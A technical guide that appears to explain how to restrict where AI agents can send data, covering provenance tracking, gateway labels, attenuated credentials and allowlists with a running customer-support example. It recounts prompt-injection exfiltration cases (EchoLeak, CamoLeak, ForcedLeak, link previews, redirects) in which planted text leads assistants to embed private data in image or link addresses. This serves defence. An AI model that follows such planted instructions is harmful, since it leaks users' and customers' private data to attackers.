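Anthropic's rule, as Paul found it, let a page create new permitted addresses in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI's index check is stricter, because the attacker has to prepare the addresses beforehand and can't tailor them to what the agent turns out to know. But both rules can still permit addresses that the attacker owns.

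Neither rule covers requests that other programs make. Suppose a stranger's text leads the support agent to put an image link in the summary, with the customer's name in the link's address. If the document service loads the image to build the report, the request comes from its machines, where neither check runs. Neither rule covers the text of a web search either, because that text isn't an address.

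### The origin of an argument

Besides web addresses, an agent fills in arguments such as the recipient of an email, the amount of a payment and the text of a report. A company may want to refuse a call if a stranger supplied any of these values. The simplest test, much like Anthropic's rule for addresses, is whether the value appeared earlier in the conversation. This test is weak because a stranger's text passes as soon as any tool has returned it.

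*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) proposes a stronger one, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM). A reference monitor is a component that must approve every access to a protected resource. ARM runs as a program between the agent and its MCP servers, so every call and every result passes through it. As the session runs, ARM builds a graph of the data each call used and returned. Unlike the company's call graph, this graph covers only the current session.

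ARM assigns each piece of data one of five trust levels:

1. Tool descriptions, which a server's owner can rewrite
2. Output from untrusted tools, such as web pages
3. Output from trusted tools
4. The user's messages
5. The operator's own instructions to the agent

A call then gets the lowest level found among its data ancestors, meaning all the data that contributed to it directly or through earlier calls:

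MinTrust(call) = the minimum trust level over all the call's data ancestors.

A call with no data ancestors gets level 5. By default, ARM refuses calls below level 3.

Suppose the support company applies this threshold to send_email in the Munich request. The employee's message has level 4 and the account record, from the company's own database, has level 3. The web page about the error code has level 2. The agent writes a summary from all of these, and make_report turns it into a finished file, which the company labels as trusted output, level 3. The email carries the file, so

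MinTrust(send_email) = min(4, 3, 2, 3) = 2.

ARM blocks the email because it traces the contents back past make_report to the web page. The simple test would have allowed the email, because the contents appear in the output of make_report, a tool the company trusts. Blocking it is right if a stranger's instructions got from the page into the summary, but if the page only explained an error code, ARM has blocked a legitimate email to the right person.

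The example also assumes that someone knows which data went into the summary. Chinaei's algorithm assumes the inputs of each call are known, but a language model can draw on anything it has read. A cautious company would have to count the whole conversation as input, and then one web search would lower the trust of every later call.

Chinaei tested ARM on three attack scenarios. In one, text from a stranger's email passes through a formatting tool before the agent sends it on. In another, a contact record has a trusted name but an email address that an outsider supplied, which ARM catches because it can label each field of a record separately. ARM also tracks refused calls, since a refusal can itself reveal information. ARM blocked all three attacks and the simple test blocked none. Each decision took less than a millisecond. But Chinaei built each scenario around a feature that the simple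 test lacks. The results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't show how many real attacks it would stop or how much ordinary work it would block.

### Calls that the graph does not contain

ARM's graph records only calls that pass through ARM, so it includes the request to make_report but not the document service's call to its translation provider.

Suppose the agent handles the Munich request without a web search. The recorded ancestors of the email are the employee's message, the account record and the finished report. Their minimum level is min(4, 3, 3) = 3, so the email goes out. But the German text in the report came from a translation provider that the company has never vetted, so it should have level 2. If the graph included that provider's output, the minimum would be 2 and ARM would refuse the email. An attacker who had broken into the translation provider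 could add a false payment instruction to the report, which would reach the manager labeled as output from a trusted tool.

A hidden call can lead ARM to approve something it should refuse, but never to refuse something it should approve, because removing an item from a list can raise its minimum but never lower it. An operator would probably notice wrongful refusals, because employees would complain about blocked work, but a wrongly approved email would draw no such complaints.

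The company can correct for this with the reachable sets from its call graph. It can label the output of make_report by the least trusted party in the tool's reachable set, rather than by its trust in the document service, and treat an "unknown" entry as untrusted. The output would then have level 2, whether or not ARM saw the inner call. However, every email with a report attached would fall below the threshold, so the company would need to have a person approve each one or use a vendor whose subcontractors it had vetted.

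Even with a complete graph, the minimum-trust rule wouldn't restrict who receives the data, because it depends only on the data's sources. The account data in the summary comes from the company's own database, a highly trusted source, so the rule allows it to be passed on. To control who may receive particular data, the company needs rules based on confidentiality labels.

### Uses of provenance records

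A company that knows where its tools and data came from can act quickly when something goes wrong. After the Postmark incident, a company that had recorded the package version behind each email could have listed every message sent with version 1.0.16, told the people affected and replaced only the passwords those messages contained. Without that record, it would have had to search its mail logs or assume that every message had been exposed.

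Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on tracing what agents do, and list audit, debugging, failure recovery and safety checks among the uses of these traces. They also distinguish influence from support, because a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. A trace can therefore show that an agent took a recipient's address from a web page, but someone still has to judge whether the address was appropriate.

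Audit records also need protection against tampering. Wang and colleagues found few reports of traces with such protection. ARM provides a simple form of it by including in each log entry a hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The log still contains only what ARM could observe.

Provenance is most valuable as an input to other rules. SLSA makes this division for build records, which supply evidence of what happened, while a separate policy settles whether that was acceptable. The support company could write two policies of this kind:

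- The recipient of an email must come from the manager field of the account record, and never from text that the agent read elsewhere.
- A new version of an installed tool must come from the vendor's own source repository, and someone must review what changed before the company adopts it.

The rule about recipients would stop a stranger's web page from redirecting customer records, however persuasive its text, as long as outsiders can't edit the manager field. It would not have stopped the hidden copies in the Postmark incident, because the package added the extra recipient after the agent had made its call. A check on the agent's arguments would have found only the manager's address. To catch the copy, the company would have needed to check the finished email after the tool's code had run.

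## Deciding where in the pipeline to enforce a limit

A correct rule can fail if it runs in the wrong place. For example, a check on the agent's arguments would have missed the hidden copies in the Postmark incident. The support company can run its rules in four places: the agent runtime, a gateway that relays calls to tool servers, a proxy that relays outgoing network traffic, and the machine where a tool runs.

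### What a rule can use in each place

| Place | Information available | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Tool name, arguments and the conversation so far | Refuse an email to anyone but the account's manager |
| Gateway | Full request and result of every call it relays, for all connected agents | Refuse make_report once any agent in the session has read an account |
| Network proxy | Usually the host name and the amount of data | Refuse connections to hosts outside a short list |
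| The tool's machine | Files, programs and network addresses that the tool uses | Let read_account connect only to the database |

Rules enforced close to the model have the most information about what a tool call means. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares what controls in different positions can inspect. A permission check inside the runtime has the tool's name, its arguments and the session. A control in the operating system gets file paths and network addresses but can't connect them to a particular tool or session, and it also picks up activity from unrelated programs. Most traffic is encrypted, so a proxy could detect that a tool contacted the mail provider but not who the email was for.

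Rules enforced further from the model are harder to write but can cover more. A hook in the runtime covers one agent, and a gateway covers every agent that connects through it. A proxy can block connections that no agent requested. Toyoda and colleagues found that a control checks only the calls that pass through it, so it misses a nested call unless the tool routes that call through it.

The company should therefore enforce limits in more than one place. The rule that only the account's manager may receive the data belongs in the runtime, which handles both the account record and the recipient field. A gateway could apply the same rule if it relays both calls. The rule that data may go only to listed hosts belongs in the proxy or on the tool's machine. Which combination is possible depends on who runs the tool.

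### Local tools, self-hosted servers and other firms' servers

When a tool such as read_account runs on the company's own machines, the best place to limit where it can send data is the machine itself. The Model Context Protocol project warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the application that starts them. It recommends running them in a sandbox, a restricted environment with little access to files or the network by default, where the user explicitly grants any other access the tool needs. The read_account tool needs only one database, so if an update made it send records to an outside server, the sandbox would block the connection, regardless of the tool's description or signature.

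This works less well for a mail tool, which has to contact a mail provider. The company could let the tool connect only to the company's own mail server, which receives the finished message with all its recipients and can reject it. That would have caught the hidden copies.

If the company instead ran the document software on its own servers, the runtime or gateway would check the text going in, and a proxy between the software and the translation provider would handle their connection. The company could then refuse that connection or approve the provider by name, but it would have to install, update and secure the software itself.

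Because make_report runs on the document service's own machines, the company's runtime or gateway can control only whether make_report is called and what text is sent to it. The call to the translation provider starts on the document service's network, and only that firm can limit it.

The company should therefore count the operator of a third-party tool, and everyone the operator may pass data to, as recipients. The reachable set of make_report consists of the document service, the translation provider and the image host, so the company should allow a call only if it would be willing to send the same text directly to all three. If a tool's reachable set contains "unknown", the company should send only text it could publish.

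Onward connections are common, which helps justify a rule that may seem harsh. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 servers that use OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act on a user's account in another, and found that 81 of them (68%) connect to further services on the user's behalf. The sample is small and leaves out servers with strict enterprise access controls, so the share may differ elsewhere. The study also counted only connections made with delegated access to another service, so it would probably miss the translation provider, which the document service presumably pays itself.

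### What contracts and settings can add

A contract can limit calls that the company's own software can't reach. It can name the permitted subcontractors, forbid others, require notice of changes and give the company a right to inspect. For personal data, Article 28 of the GDPR supplies some of these terms. A firm with general permission to use subcontractors must give the customer a chance to object to new ones. It must also bind subcontractors to the same data protection obligations, and it stays liable to the customer if they breach those obligations.

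None of this blocks a call. If the document service breaks the contract, the translation provider still gets the complaint, and the company may not find out. A contract is good evidence for approving a destination, and it gives the company a remedy if the approval proves wrong.

Settings can do more, because they can remove a recipient. If the document service lets customers turn translation off, the agent could write the summary in German itself and use make_report only for the layout. The data could then no longer reach the translation provider, if the setting works as the vendor describes.

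The company can also control which servers its agents connect to. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's Enterprise Managed Authorization lets an organisation do this centrally, through the identity provider that handles its staff logins. This stops an employee from connecting the support agent to an unapproved document service, but it doesn't limit what an approved service does with the data.

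### Tokens that are valid for one service

An agent can send some limits along with a call. When it calls a remote tool, it often presents a token, a string that shows what its holder may do. If the token works for many services, any service that receives it could use it to call the others.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the standard, requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and requires the server to reject any token issued for a different service. If the server calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service and must not pass on the client's token.

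Besides keeping logs accurate, the ban on passing tokens through protects controls such as limits on how often callers can make requests. These controls may depend on the token's intended recipient, so a forwarded token can defeat them. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token to enter the others. Under the ban, a token stolen from the support company's document service works only on that service.

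Tokens should also carry few permissions. The Model Context Protocol project recommends starting with a minimal set and requesting more only when an operation needs it. But if a server doesn't specify which permissions a request needs, the standard calls for the client to request every permission the server lists. The company should check what its client requested, since it may be more than the minimum.

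These rules protect only servers that use them. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and the MCP project tells servers that run as local processes to take their credentials from the environment instead. Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of 7,973 live remote servers required no authentication. Most of those they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone who connected to it access more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. All 119 OAuth servers they tested had at least one login flaw.

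Even a perfect implementation of the standard limits only who may use a credential. It doesn't restrict other data, so the document service can use its own valid token to send the text of the customer's complaint to the translation provider and still comply fully.

### Credentials that can only get narrower

When each hop uses a separate token, the document service's token for the translation provider doesn't depend on what the support company allowed. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines one way to connect the tokens. A program presents its token to an authorisation server and requests a new one for the next service, and the server can issue one with fewer permissions.

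Sources disagree about whether an exchanged token shows who took part in the chain. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) says the token has no record of the original chain. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that the standard lets a token list the successive parties in nested fields. Muruaga is right about the format, but the fields only record the chain and don't require each party to have fewer permissions than the last.

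Token exchange also needs a request to the authorisation server at every hop. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) avoids this with macaroons, credentials that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. In the paper's tests, adding a restriction locally was 30 times faster than exchanging a token. Speed matters little for a support request with two or three hops, and a central server can refuse any hop. Macaroons are more useful where the next hop belongs to a firm that has no account with the company's authorisation server.

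A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a text and a secret key. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. CAPMAS gives the example of a credential that one agent limits to a single domain and the next agent limits to reading only. The same method can narrow access for make_report if the company lets the document service fetch account data from the company's record server instead of putting the data in the call. The employee's request then leads to the following steps.

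1. The company's identity service creates a credential for this request, using a key K that only the company holds:
 s₀ = HMAC(K, "read account 4417")
2. The runtime adds a restriction and gives the document service the list of restrictions and s₁:
 s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "fields: complaint, usage")
3. The document service adds another and gives the translation provider the longer list and s₂:
 s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "fields: complaint")

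When the translation provider asks for data, the record server starts from K, recomputes the codes from the list and checks that the last one equals s₂. It then applies all the restrictions together:

{complaint, usage} ∩ {complaint} = {complaint}

where ∩ keeps only what both sets contain. The translation provider can therefore fetch the complaint but not the usage figures. To remove the last restriction it would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. Adding "fields: everything" would not help either, because the earlier restrictions still apply.

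The company can rely on the limit at the first hop, because no firm that receives the credential can use it to fetch the customer's phone number. The limit at the second hop depends on the document service, which could pass on s₁ unchanged, or fetch the complaint itself and forward a copy. Narrowing a credential also leaves earlier ones valid, so the company should add an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes, at the first step.

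Macaroons are awkward to use across several firms, because checking one requires the secret key, and anyone who has the key can also forge credentials. This isn't a problem in the example, where the company's own server does the checking. CAPMAS likewise assumes a single network where services ask a shared identity service to check their tokens. But if the document service had to check a credential that the company issued, the company would have to share its key.

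| Credential | Who can narrow it | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OAuth token | Only the issuer | The issuer's public key, or a request to the issuer |
| Macaroon | Any holder | The secret key |
| Biscuit | Any holder | A public key |

Biscuit, a newer format that Prakash builds on, uses public-key signatures, so a firm can check a credential without being able to forge one. Veski and colleagues rejected it as too large and slow for frequent messages between agents. Prakash measured an extra 340 to 380 bytes per hop and less than a millisecond to check a chain of five hops. In a test with a real model, the whole protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. For the support company, that overhead is small compared with the benefit of not sharing a key.

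Standards for such credentials are still drafts. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes a token that lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. A holder can derive new tokens from it, but only with equal or narrower permissions. The company could use one to fix the recipient of send_email to the manager's address. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, aims to let any checker confirm, without contacting a server, that no hop has more authority than the one before. Either would help only with vendors that adopt it.

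### Labels at a gateway

A credential usually grants permissions regardless of what the agent has already done. A token that allows both reading accounts and calling outside tools would let the agent do one after the other. A gateway can keep a history of the session and refuse an outside call after the agent has read an account.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a system that enforces limits at a gateway. Each tool has two labels, one for the confidentiality of the data it reads and one for the confidentiality of the places it writes to. Each label is either high or low. The gateway also keeps a level for the session, updates it after each call, and blocks any call that would break the policy at the session's current level.

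The only evidence for SAMOS is Ntousakis's test on a published attack against GitHub's MCP server. In the attack, a stranger's text in a public repository could lead an agent to copy information from the user's private repositories into the public one. Under SAMOS, reading the public text sets the session's label to low. The gateway then refuses to let the agent open a private repository, which has a high label.

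The same policy would interfere with the Munich request. If the agent searched the web first, the session would be low-confidentiality and the gateway would refuse read_account. If it read the account first, a rule against sending confidential data to outside tools would block the web search. Ntousakis suggests, as future work, giving the public lookup to a separate agent in its own low-confidentiality session. For the support company, that agent would receive only the error code.

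SAMOS requires someone to label every tool by hand, all calls to go through the gateway, and every tool to behave as labeled. A single label doesn't fit a tool that can read both public and private data, so the tool has to return a label with each result or its developer has to split it in two. The support company would have the same problem with send_email, which can reach a colleague or a stranger.

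Ntousakis adds a second set of annotations for the tool's machine, listing the network addresses, files, programs, libraries and environment variables that the tool needs. The person who deploys the tool can turn these into container settings. For example, a tool that only adds numbers would get no network access. These settings can also restrain a dishonest tool, but only on a machine the company controls.

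### Delegation rules that accumulate

Muruaga's system also runs at a gateway, but its main concern is what happens when one agent delegates work to another. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the pairs of actions that nobody may combine in one session (X). When an agent delegates, the gateway combines its scope with the scope set for the sub-agent's role:

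S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A permission holds only if both scopes grant it, and a ban in either scope applies. For example, the support agent might hand the formatting to a sub-agent whose role is report writer.

| Part of the scope | Support agent | Report writer's role | What the sub-agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Account 4417, document service, staff mail | Document service, image library | Document service |
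| Actions | Read record, send inside, send outside | Send outside, delete | Send outside |
| Data | Public, customer | Public, customer | Public, customer |
| Banned pairs | Read record with send outside | Delete with send outside | Both bans |

The role includes access to the image library and the right to delete, but the sub-agent gets neither because the support agent had neither. An attacker who took over the sub-agent could use only the permissions in the last column.

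Budgets work in a similar way. The company sets limits on things like delegation depth, the number of irreversible actions and computing cost, and a sub-agent inherits the amount already used. If the session allows one irreversible action and the support agent has sent its email, the sub-agent can't send another.

The history also applies across agents. Because the support agent has read the account, the gateway would refuse the report writer's call to make_report, which counts as sending data outside. To allow the Munich request, the company has to declare the task when the session starts, before any agent has read a stranger's text. The declaration must expressly permit both reading the account and sending data outside. It can also limit an action to particular resources, so the company could allow outside sending only to the document service.

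Muruaga proves that prohibited combinations can't occur if the list of bans is complete and the gateway handles calls one at a time. Completeness is the weak point, because removing one banned pair let about 40% of the data-stealing attacks in one benchmark succeed. Still, writing the list seems manageable. For an office agent with 32 tools, Muruaga sorted the tools into eight action types and banned seven pairs and eight longer sequences.

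The system requires every call to pass through the gateway and every tool to have the right action type. It also doesn't check arguments, so an email to the wrong colleague would pass as "send inside". The company would still need its runtime rule about the manager's address.

Both gateways treat make_report as a single call with a single label, which the company has to choose by looking at everyone the tool can reach. If the document service adds a subcontractor, the label stays the same until someone at the company changes it.

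## Writing and maintaining the list of allowed destinations

Any rule about where data may go needs a list of permitted destinations, called an allowlist, whether the rule runs in the runtime, a gateway or a proxy. The list should start empty. An allowlist blocks unknown domains by default, whereas a list of forbidden destinations would always be out of date because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes.

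With an empty list, the support agent can still read account 4417, because that data stays inside the company, but it can't search the web, make a report or send an email. Each entry the company adds allows some of these actions again, but usually allows other things too. Less specific entries tend to allow more.

### Four levels of detail

A rule can specify a host, the part of a web address that identifies a site or service, and a path, the part after the host that identifies a page or function. If many customers share a host, the rule can require a particular account. It can also restrict an argument of the call, such as the recipient of an email.

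| Level | Rule for the support agent | What the rule still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Tools may contact the document service | Any use of the document service, through anyone's account |
| Path | Tools may contact only the function that creates reports | Reports in anyone's account |
| Account | Tools may create reports only in the company's own account | Any text in the report, and anything the service does with it |
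| Argument | send_email may write only to the account's manager | Any text to the manager |

Host rules are the easiest to enforce because a proxy can apply them to encrypted traffic without decrypting it. They work well when one party controls the whole host, but they barely restrict who can receive email. Every message goes through the same mail provider, so a rule that allows the provider's host allows messages to any address.

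Only a component that can read the full address, such as the runtime or the tool itself, can enforce path rules. These rules are less useful for MCP than for ordinary web services, because an MCP server normally receives calls to all its tools at one address. If the document service also offered a tool for publishing files, a path rule couldn't block that tool while allowing make_report, but a runtime rule on the tool's name could.

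Software that checks paths can also make mistakes. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, an open-source server that connects agents to company data, could let a request leave the path its administrator had set. Its release notes list a fix from May 2026 (*github googleapis/mcp-toolbox v1.3.0*, 2026). The support company can test its own path rules by requesting addresses just outside the permitted path, written in several ways, and confirming that the runtime refuses them all.

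An account rule depends on the login that a call uses. If a stranger's text gives the agent the stranger's access key, the agent could create a report in the stranger's account on a host and path that the company permits. The security company PromptArmor's guide *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) recommends asking whether this could happen before approving any domain. A gateway can prevent it by attaching the company's key to each call and removing any other key.

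Rules on a tool's arguments are the most precise, but they require a separate field for the destination, as in send_email. Rules at any level don't apply to the document service's subcontractors, so the entry for make_report should also list the translation provider and the image host, along with the date the company last confirmed them.

### Three sources for the entries

An administrator can write a fixed list of allowed destinations, the employee can name a destination in the request, or the runtime can look one up in a record the company trusts.

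| Source | Who could corrupt it | What it supplies in the Munich request |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's fixed list | Anyone who can edit the settings | The search provider, the mail provider, and the document service with its subcontractors |
| The employee's request | A stranger whose text the employee pastes in | Nothing, because the employee wrote "its manager" without an address |
| A trusted record | Anyone who can edit that field of the record | The manager's address |

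A fixed list works well for services that every task uses but poorly for recipients, because it has to include everyone that any task might need. If the company has 300 employees, the list contains at least 300 addresses, though the Munich request needs only one.

A destination taken from the employee's request gives the agent a much narrower permission, which expires with the task, but a program has to extract that destination from an ordinary sentence. If a language model does this, it should see only the employee's message and none of the web pages or emails that the agent reads later. When the request describes the recipient without naming one, the program can look up the destination in a record.

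The company can combine the three sources. Let F be the recipients on the fixed list, N those that the request names and T those that the trusted record supplies for this task. The agent may then write to

F ∩ (N ∪ T).

For the Munich request, F has 300 addresses, N is empty and T contains only the manager's address, so the result is that one address. If an employee asks the agent to write to an outside address, N contains it but F doesn't, so the runtime refuses the call until an administrator adds the address to F.

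### Environment Steering

Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model drafts the rules for each task, ordinary software enforces them, and the agent gets refused calls back with advice on how to correct them.

The method treats the agent's session as a database. Each tool has one table for its inputs and one for its outputs, and every row records its task and step. Another table holds facts from the user's request, which the method trusts. When the agent requests a tool call, the software treats the arguments as a new row for the tool's input table and runs the tool only if that row satisfies the rules. The software checks the agent's final answer to the user in a similar way.

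Each rule has a few standard parts. SINK names the table that the rule protects, and SOURCE names a table that a value must come from. DIMENSION adds tables that supply context, such as the facts from the request. CONSTRAINT states the condition, and ON FAIL sets the response to a violation. In this notation, a rule for the Munich request could look like this:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED ReadAccountOutput AS Account
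SINK SendEmailInput AS Email
CONSTRAINT Account.account_id = '4417'
  AND Email.recipient = Account.manager_email
ON FAIL RETRY('Use the manager in the record for 4417.')
```

The email goes out only if its recipient matches the manager's address in a row that read_account returned for account 4417.

In the researchers' tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the rules from the request, the tool descriptions and a few worked examples. For shopping tasks it wrote 3 to 12 rules each. Its instructions for email and payments distinguish three situations:

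- If the request names the recipient, the call's recipient must match it.
- If the request points to a source that contains the recipient, such as a bill, the value must appear in that source. A language model also checks that nobody planted it there with a prompt injection.
- If the task gives no reason to contact anyone, the rule compares the recipient with a dummy value that no real address equals, so every call fails.

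According to the instructions, the recipient rule is sufficient in the first situation. If only the authorised person can receive the message, private data can't reach an attacker, whatever the body contains. The instructions therefore advise against scanning the body for secrets, since such scans also block legitimate messages.

The argument is sound only if the rule covers everyone who receives the message. The method's database engine can't compare lists of addresses, such as the copy fields of an email, so the instructions leave those fields unrestricted. The support company should remove them from send_email and also check the finished message at its mail server. Even a message to the correct recipient may be inappropriate, because the manager may not need the customer's card number.

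The method has larger gaps for transitive calls. Summers and colleagues leave data flows inside tools to future work, so the call from make_report to the translation provider would not appear in any of the tables. The instructions also tell the model not to write rules for tools that only search or read, because agents need to try many different queries. As a result, web_search gets no rule, even though it sends its query to an outside company.

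A person should also review the drafted rules. The model was instructed to write a rule for a web-browsing tool only if the task names a site. For a task that asked only for a smart watch, it still wrote a rule that blocked every page. That rule was too strict, but Summers and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may also be too permissive or missing.

When a call fails, the agent receives the condition the call violated, the rule's message, and the names of the tables that can supply a valid value. Suppose a web page persuades the support agent to send the summary to a stranger. The software blocks the email and prompts the model to rewrite the call as a database statement that takes the recipient from one of those tables. The new statement would select the manager's address from the output of read_account. The software checks it like any other call and, if it passes, sends the email.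 The agent keeps its earlier work. In the paper's tests, ending the session or returning a vague warning stopped attacks about as well, but the agents finished fewer tasks.

### Allowed services that fetch addresses for others

Even a correct entry can let data reach anywhere on the internet if the service it lists will contact any address a caller supplies.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security group Aim Labs extracted private data from it by emailing an employee. When Copilot later read the email while answering an unrelated question, the text led it to include an image whose address contained private data. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee didn't have to click anything.

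Microsoft had anticipated leaks through images, so the page had a content security policy, which lists the hosts the browser may load from. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and Teams had a service that fetched URLs for callers. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams sent the data to the attacker's server.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the incident, dates the discovery to January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

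The list that Ravia published in 2025 also included Bing. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) showed that Bing's image search would fetch addresses too, which let data leave Copilot after an employee clicked a link. Microsoft rated this flaw critical and has fixed it as well. Someone who checked whether each host on the list fetches addresses for others might have found the problem with Bing before Varonis did.

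Varonis, a data security company, recommends this review. The support company can do it by hosting a page on its own server, entering the page's address everywhere a permitted service accepts one, and watching the server's log for requests. If a service requests the page, its entry on the list effectively permits every host on the internet, and the company should remove the entry or narrow it to functions that don't fetch anything.

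The document service would probably fail this test, since it may load images from addresses in the text. The company could strip image links from the summary before calling make_report, and send the usage chart as a file.

GitHub had a more careful version of the same arrangement. Its image proxy, Camo, fetches outside images for pages on GitHub, but only from addresses that GitHub has signed in advance, so an attacker can't have an AI assistant compose a new address that contains private data. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that this wasn't enough to protect Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant for programmers. A Legit Security researcher obtained many signed addresses beforehand, and hidden text in a proposed code change led the assistant to load them in an order that spelled out private data.

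The signature proved that GitHub had approved each address, but the choice of addresses still leaked the data, as it did with the links in Paul's test of Claude. With one signed image per character, leaking a ten-digit phone number takes ten images.

GitHub fixed the vulnerability by no longer displaying images in Copilot Chat, and reported the fix complete as of August 14, 2025. Losing images matters little to users of a tool that mostly discusses code. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, lists press coverage from October 8. A company can test its own chat window by having the agent include an image from a test server and confirming that the server receives no request.

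Slack, Telegram and similar messaging apps also request any link in a message to show a preview with a title and picture. If a stranger's text leads an agent to post a link that contains private data, the preview request sends that data to the linked site before anyone clicks. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, credits Johann Rehberger with advice on this risk.

Programs that post to Slack can turn off link previews for each message. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, a popular agent that people control through chat apps, was exposed by default on Telegram. It also gives the setting that disables previews there. PromptArmor runs a test site that shows whether an app requested a link. The test is worth repeating for each combination of agent and app, because a setting in Telegram doesn't affect Slack.

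### Hosts where outsiders also have accounts

Ravia's team had also found a way to get data out of Copilot through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Microsoft's policy allowed every SharePoint site, presumably because customers keep their documents on many different ones. But anyone can become a SharePoint customer, so the policy also allowed an attacker's site. This route was weaker than the one through Teams because the employee first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

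PromptArmor gives several everyday examples of allowed destinations through which an agent could leak data. Developers permit npm so that their agents can install packages, but anyone with a free account can publish there, so an agent could publish private data. GitHub has the same problem with public repositories. A company that uses Google Docs may permit its host, but that host also accepts submissions to Google Forms, including forms that attackers create. An entry that covers all of a cloud provider's customers, such as one for every Amazon storage address, also covers any attacker who rents storage there.

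When a service gives each customer its own address, the company can list the exact customer address the agent needs. Google Forms doesn't do this, so the company has to restrict the account or the action instead. For example, an agent that reads packages from npm doesn't need permission to publish them. The company can also host its own copy of the packages it needs and remove npm from the agent's list.

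An employee can check an entry by opening an ordinary outside account on the same service and trying to have the agent send test data to that account. If the data arrives, the entry is too broad. This test is also worth running on the document service, because its other customers share its host.

### Domains that lapse

A company keeps a domain name only as long as it pays for the registration. Salesforce restricted where its Agentforce agents' pages could load images from. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed a flaw in Agentforce that it called ForcedLeak. An attacker could put instructions into a public sales enquiry form, and when an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent would gather customer data and place it in the address of an image.

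The policy should have blocked the image, but Willison (2025) explains that it still allowed a domain Salesforce had let expire. The researchers registered that domain, which gave them control of a destination on Salesforce's list for only the cost of registration.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce recovered the expired domain and now blocks its agents from sending output to any address outside a list of trusted ones. The restriction matters more than the recovery because it also covers addresses that don't involve an expired domain, but it depends on the list being up to date.

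A simple monthly script can check for lapsed domains. Registration records usually give a domain's expiry date and registrar, so the script can compare them with stored copies and warn the company well before a domain expires. The company should also check subdomains. If one points to cloud storage that the company has since closed, someone else may be able to claim that storage and receive whatever the agent sends there.

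The company should also delete entries that the agent hasn't used for, say, three months. This check would probably have caught Salesforce's expired domain, since an expired domain serves no legitimate traffic. Each entry needs an owner and a stated purpose, or nobody will risk removing it.

A destination deleted from one product's list may remain on another's. PromptArmor notes that Anthropic's chat app, its Claude Code programming agent on employees' computers, and the cloud version of Claude Code have separate network settings. A company that uses all three has to update each one or generate all the settings from one master list.

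### Redirects

A permitted host can also redirect a program to another address, so a program that checks only the first address can end up anywhere.

In versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox, the web tools followed redirects without restricting where they led, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-14540*, published on July 31, 2026. A crafted request could therefore make the server contact an arbitrary outside address or a machine on the company's internal network.

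OSV first listed version 1.4.0 as affected, but its August 1 revision gives 1.4.0 as the version with the fix. Users should install a later version and test it themselves.

A page on a permitted host that redirects to a server outside the list can test whether a tool checks redirects. If the outside server receives a request, the tool fails the test. The fix is to refuse redirects or check each new address against the list before following it. The tool should also refuse addresses on the internal network unless its job requires them. A network proxy can also block these redirects, because a redirect to a new host opens a new connection, which the proxy can refuse.

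Another Toolbox flaw could expose a login token as well as data. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481*, a tool for reading health records accepted the address of the next page of results without checking it, then attached the token to the request, whatever the host. A permitted-host check would have prevented the request. Sending the token only to the service that issued it would have protected the token even without that check. Both protections are easy enough to use together.

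### Products that block the network by default

Some products now start with little or no network access. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, limits outgoing requests that could carry private data to an attacker. It began rolling out to personal accounts and some business accounts in June 2026, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI Help*.

Lockdown Mode doesn't stop prompt injection. OpenAI warns on its help page, which Willison quotes, that instructions in a cached web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Willison still thinks OpenAI is restricting the right thing. He argues that data theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, and that removing the last reduces an agent's usefulness the least. He also approves of limits that don't rely on another AI model's judgement. But he infers from the setting's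 existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

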